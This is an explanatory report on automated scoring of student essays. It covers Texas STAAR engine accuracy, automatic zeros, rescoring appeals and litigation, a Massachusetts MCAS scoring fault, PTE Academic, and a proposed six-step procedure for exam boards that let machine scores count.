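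The Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration* covers 9.69 million answers from that spring's reading tests. The automated scoring engine predicts human scores from measures of writing quality, such as spelling and sentence variety, and features related to meaning. Its developers first trained it on answers from earlier tests. After the spring tests closed, they retrained it on spring answers that people had scored, then rescored all the answers.

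The engine alone scored about 72% of the answers. People scored 10% that the agency chose at random, 16% on which the engine had low confidence and 2% that looked unusual. They did not see the engine's scores.

In the random sample, the engine matched the human score on 87% of short answers, while two human scorers matched each other on 85%. This comparison slightly favours the engine, because an expert had already settled some of the human scores it was compared with. Essays were harder to score. On the scale from 0 to 6 for ideas, the engine's score differed from the human score by at least two points on 7% to 13% of essays, depending on the question.

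The low-confidence flags worked only partly. On the flagged short answers, the engine's agreement with human scorers fell to 73%. By a rough calculation, these answers made up just under a fifth of those the engine could have flagged and contained about two fifths of the disagreements. That is twice as many as a random selection of the same size would contain, but fewer than the 60% assumed in the earlier routing example. Two human scorers also agreed with each other less often on these answers (79%), so some of them were hard for people to score too.

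Fixed rules give an essay a zero, without a person reading it, if it has eight words or fewer, is mostly copied text, is a refusal such as "I don't know", or is written mainly in Spanish. About 10% of the 3.2 million essays received a zero this way, and in grade 3 the share was almost 16%. Most of these zeros were probably correct. But the agency leaves these essays out of its random sample, so the agreement figures would not reveal a badly chosen rule.

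The agency also compared engine and human scores for seven groups of students, including Black, Latino and White students and those still learning English. The average difference was at most 0.05 standard deviations in every group. This is more than most programmes publish, but the comparison omits the automatic zeros, which may be more common among students learning English. It also has no separate figures for Asian American students, for whom GPT-4o's scores were harshest in the ETS study.

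### The dispute over zeros

In the engine's first live round, in December 2023, about eight in ten written answers on the English II exam received a zero. About a quarter received a zero the previous spring, when only people scored the exam, according to *STAAR test scores are low as we all knew they would be*, by the teachers' union Texas AFT. The agency replied that many students who take the test in autumn are retaking it after a poor result.

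Both the students and the scoring had changed, so the two figures can't show which caused the increase. The state could have found out by having people blindly score a random sample of the December zeros. It did something similar in the spring, when people and the engine both scored about 41,000 tenth-grade essays. The engine's average for ideas was 2.91 and the human average was 2.80, so the engine was slightly more generous. General harshness is therefore unlikely to explain low scores that spring, but the comparison does not cover the December test.

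In August 2024, five school districts sued to stop Texas from publishing school ratings based partly on these scores, and 28 more joined them. Their *Amended Petition for Declaratory Judgment and Application for Temporary Injunctive Relief* (2024) accused the state of introducing computer scoring without ensuring that results stayed valid and reliable. An appeals court ruled for the state in July 2025. Two testing specialists who advise the state had defended automated scoring, and the districts had called no testing expert of their own. The ruling therefore reflects the evidence the districts brought more than the engine's error rate.

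### What rescoring showed

A school district or parent can ask for a person to rescore an answer. The request costs $50 unless the score changes, and the score can't go down. Requests about the reading tests rose from 2,758 in spring 2024 to 21,620 in 2025 and 64,489 in 2026. Dallas alone reports sending more than 4,600 answers in 2024, so the state and the district evidently count differently, but that hardly explains the rise. The director of a Texas school accountability centre told Menchaca that superintendents had learned about the process from each other and from the news.

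Human reviewers raised more than 13,300 scores in 2026, about 21% of rescore requests. The News-Journal's *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests* (2025) reported a rate of 28% for 2025 as of July, with some reviews still under way. Ordinary disagreement between raters may explain much of these increases. In the 2024 random sample, two trained raters gave different scores for ideas on 31% to 40% of essays, so a second reading would raise 15% to 20% of essays by chance and lower as many. In Texas, only the increases take effect. Districts also choose tests whose scores they expect to rise.

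Of the scores raised in 2026, the engine had given 58% and people 42%. If people still scored a little over a quarter of the answers, as in 2024, their scores were more likely to be raised than the engine's. But people score the difficult answers, and these percentages don't account for how many requests concerned each kind of score, so they can't show whether the engine or the human raters made more mistakes.

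In 2025, Dallas sent about 450 third-grade tests for rescoring and 85% came back higher, nearly 40% of them by at least four points out of ten. Statewide, scores rose on about 70% of the third-grade tests that districts submitted. Chance can't explain a gap this large in one grade, which suggests a specific fault in how the engine, the raters or both scored that test. The Dallas superintendent asked publicly what had happened, and the state should have rescored a random sample of third-grade essays to find out.

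Small corrections can matter to a student. At one Dallas high school, 22 of 59 rescored tests went up, and seven students passed an English exam they had failed, so some of them no longer had to take remedial English. The school's principal doubted that parents there, most of whom have low incomes, would risk $50 on a request. The district made the requests itself, and at $50 each the unsuccessful ones would have cost it about $176,000. A district that can't afford this will find fewer errors, even if its students' scores are no more accurate.

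Rescoring changed the scores of fewer than 0.5% of all open-ended reading answers in 2026, according to San Angelo LIVE!'s *STAAR Rescoring Requests Spike After Schools Question Computer Grading* (2026). As with the Estonian appeals, this figure is not an error rate, because nobody checked the unchallenged scores.

A systematic review can help more students than rescoring requests do. In September 2026, about 27,200 Texas students received extra credit after experts conducted an annual review of brief typed answers, such as a word or a number. That was twice as many students as that year's rescoring requests helped, and nobody had to pay for a request. Menchaca (2026) reported in *11 Texas districts, campuses to see A-F ratings increase* that the engine had scored none of these answers, so the correction is not evidence against it.

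### A teacher finds the error in Massachusetts

In mid-July 2025, a third-grade teacher in Lowell, Massachusetts, noticed that some scores on the state's MCAS tests did not fit the essays. A district official rescored three of the essays. One score was off by one point and another by two, and the third essay had received 0 out of 7 when she thought it deserved a 6, according to *More than 1,000 MCAS essays scored incorrectly due to AI mishap*, a Boston.com story.

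The district could act quickly because Massachusetts sends schools preliminary results and gives them a period to report discrepancies. The testing contractor, Cognia, investigated, rescored the affected essays, re-examined random batches of others and resolved the problem by early August. According to *More than 1,000 MCAS essays scored incorrectly due to AI mishap* (2025), about 1,400 of 750,000 essays received wrong scores, affecting 145 districts. The state attributed the errors to a temporary technical issue and said they affected one or two students per district on average, but 1,400 essays across 145 districts is nearly ten per district.

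If the 10% of essays that people re-read had included a proportionate share of the faulty ones, the readers would have seen about 140 faulty essays among some 75,000, too few to noticeably change an average or an agreement figure. A rule requiring investigation of every essay with a very large gap between the human and machine scores could have caught the fault, provided the re-reading took place after the fault began.

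According to the education newsletter ClassCloud, the Lowell official later read nearly 1,000 essays and found that the machine had taken points off without good reason, for instance when students quoted a passage without quotation marks. This is one person's judgement, but if she is right, the grader made this kind of error consistently, and correcting 1,400 essays after a temporary fault would not have fixed it.

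The state and the press called the Massachusetts system "AI", which can mean either a trained engine or an LLM, so the case is more useful as evidence about checks than about either technology. In response to the case, jimkang's *An open letter about AI grading children's essays* calls it disrespectful to ask children to do their own reading and writing and then have people look at only a tenth of the results, an objection that better accuracy would not answer.

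### PTE Academic and the views of its test-takers

PTE Academic results affect many international students' chances of studying abroad. Pearson, which owns the test, trains the scoring engine on language experts' judgements and uses it once its marks correlate highly with the experts' marks, according to the company's *How do you know PTE Academic’s computer marking works?*. Pearson had tried out a prototype on more than 10,000 people, according to its *Explaining computerized English testing in plain English* (2020).

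Pearson's PTE was long scored entirely by machine, but since 2025 people have also marked the content of answers to seven question types, including the essay, according to the test-preparation guide *PTE Scoring*. Pearson added human marking despite its years of experience with machine scoring and a commercial incentive to keep costs down. It now stresses "active human expert judgement" in *Maintaining test integrity through integration of human judgement and AI systems*.

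*Power structures and perceptions of AI fairness in high-stakes language testing* (Leaton Gray and Popov, 2025) uses PTE Academic as a case study of how fair test-takers consider AI scoring, and connects their views with who holds power in the test. Someone who needs a score for a university place has little say in how a company produces it, so high registration numbers are poor evidence that test-takers trust AI scoring.

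Both researchers had worked on an earlier report about candidates' beliefs and experiences, Richardson, Leaton Gray and colleagues' *Computer-based tests and machine marking*, which Pearson hosts on its website. Pearson (2025) also collected opinions from people who took both PTE Academic and its rival IELTS within 90 days in early 2024. These test takers could compare two real tests, but they had volunteered for a study by Pearson, which sells PTE Academic.

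A testing company can learn from people's opinions whether they accept a scoring method, but not whether it is accurate, because test-takers see a final score and can't tell which answers the engine misjudged. Someone may reasonably think that a machine treats everyone alike and still doubt that it understood their essay.

### New programmes in 2026

New Jersey was already using machine scoring when it introduced adaptive state tests, in which the questions depend on a student's earlier answers, in 2026. According to ClassCloud, a state spokesperson said that machines alone had scored about 90% of essays the year before, a larger share than in Texas.

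A presidential commission in South Korea wants to add essay-style questions to the university entrance exam, one of the most consequential tests in the country, and is considering whether AI could make their scoring fairer (Jung, 2026, *Korea considers using AI to grade CSAT essay answers*). The exam has not yet used machine essay scoring, so Korea could still run a full trial before any score counts.

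No More Marking, a British assessment company, has used AI judges since 2025. It relies on comparative judgement, in which a judge chooses the better of two pieces of writing instead of scoring each one. *The black box of AI assessment* (Christodoulou and Wheadon, 2026) reviews the first year and treats whether the judges are consistent and whether their choices reflect the right qualities as separate questions. Christodoulou and Wheadon both work for the company, and evidence from its school assessments cannot replace evidence from a national exam.

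### Why one setting can harm thousands

If 5,000 raters each score 200 of a million essays, a rater who is one point too strict harms 200 students. When an automated grader scores all the essays, a wrong setting that affects only 1% of them harms 10,000 students, the same number as 50 such raters.

In Texas, the minimum-length rule alone gave a zero to about 150,000 essays in spring 2024. If one in twenty of those zeros was wrong, about 7,500 students lost points for the same reason.

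A strict rater also stands out, because colleagues give similar answers higher scores. With a single automated grader, there are no other scores to compare, so its mistakes can look like a change in the students. This made the Texas zeros hard to interpret. The Lowell teacher noticed a fault that gave a strong essay a zero, but she might not have noticed one that took a point off every essay.

Machine errors are easier to repair than human ones once someone has found them. The affected answers usually have something in common, such as their length or the hour when the machine scored them, so the board can find and rescore them all. It can't as easily find the answers that a rater misgraded on evenings when they were tired.

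### A procedure for live use

The Texas and Massachusetts cases suggest six steps for an exam board that lets machine scores count.

1. **Run a full session in which only human scores count.** The machine scores the same answers in the background. The trial has to include the kinds of students who will take the first live test. Texas had studied its system on answers from spring 2023, but the first live round was in December, when many students were retaking the test.
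2. **Check the scores before releasing them.** For each question, the board compares how often people and the machine give each score, especially zero. It also has people read some of the automatic zeros. If they read 300 and find no mistake, the true error rate is probably below 1%, but among the 320,000 automatic zeros on Texas essays that could still mean 3,200 wrong ones.
3. **Write a halt rule in advance.** With 30,000 randomly chosen essays per question, a difference of one percentage point in the share of zeros would be clearly visible, and the board could stop releasing results until it had found the cause. The Massachusetts fault affected only 0.2% of essays, so the board needs a second trigger, such as any gap of more than half the scale between a person and the machine. It then needs enough raters to take over. In Texas, with a third of its former workforce and 21 days to report,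 a halt would probably mean late results.
4. **Tell students and schools before the exam.** A Texas lawmaker complained about the way the state had introduced automated scoring, while the agency said it had informed a committee in August 2022, according to The Dallas Express. Students should know which answers a machine will score and how to challenge a result. Each result should also state whether a person or a machine gave the score. Notice helps the board too, because schools find more errors when they know where to look.
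5. **Have a person rescore on appeal, without a fee for the student.** The person should not see the first score. If several appeals reveal the same fault, the board should search for every similar answer and correct those as well, as Cognia did, so that students who did not appeal also benefit.
6. **Publish the error rates.** The most useful figures come from a random sample that people rescore, including automatic zeros and scores that were too high. For appeals, the board should report how many concerned human scores and how many concerned machine scores, along with the share that changed in each case. It should break down both sets of figures by question and by group of students.

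Texas already does much of this and monitors its engine daily during the test, but the large errors in grade 3 were still discovered through the districts' requests.
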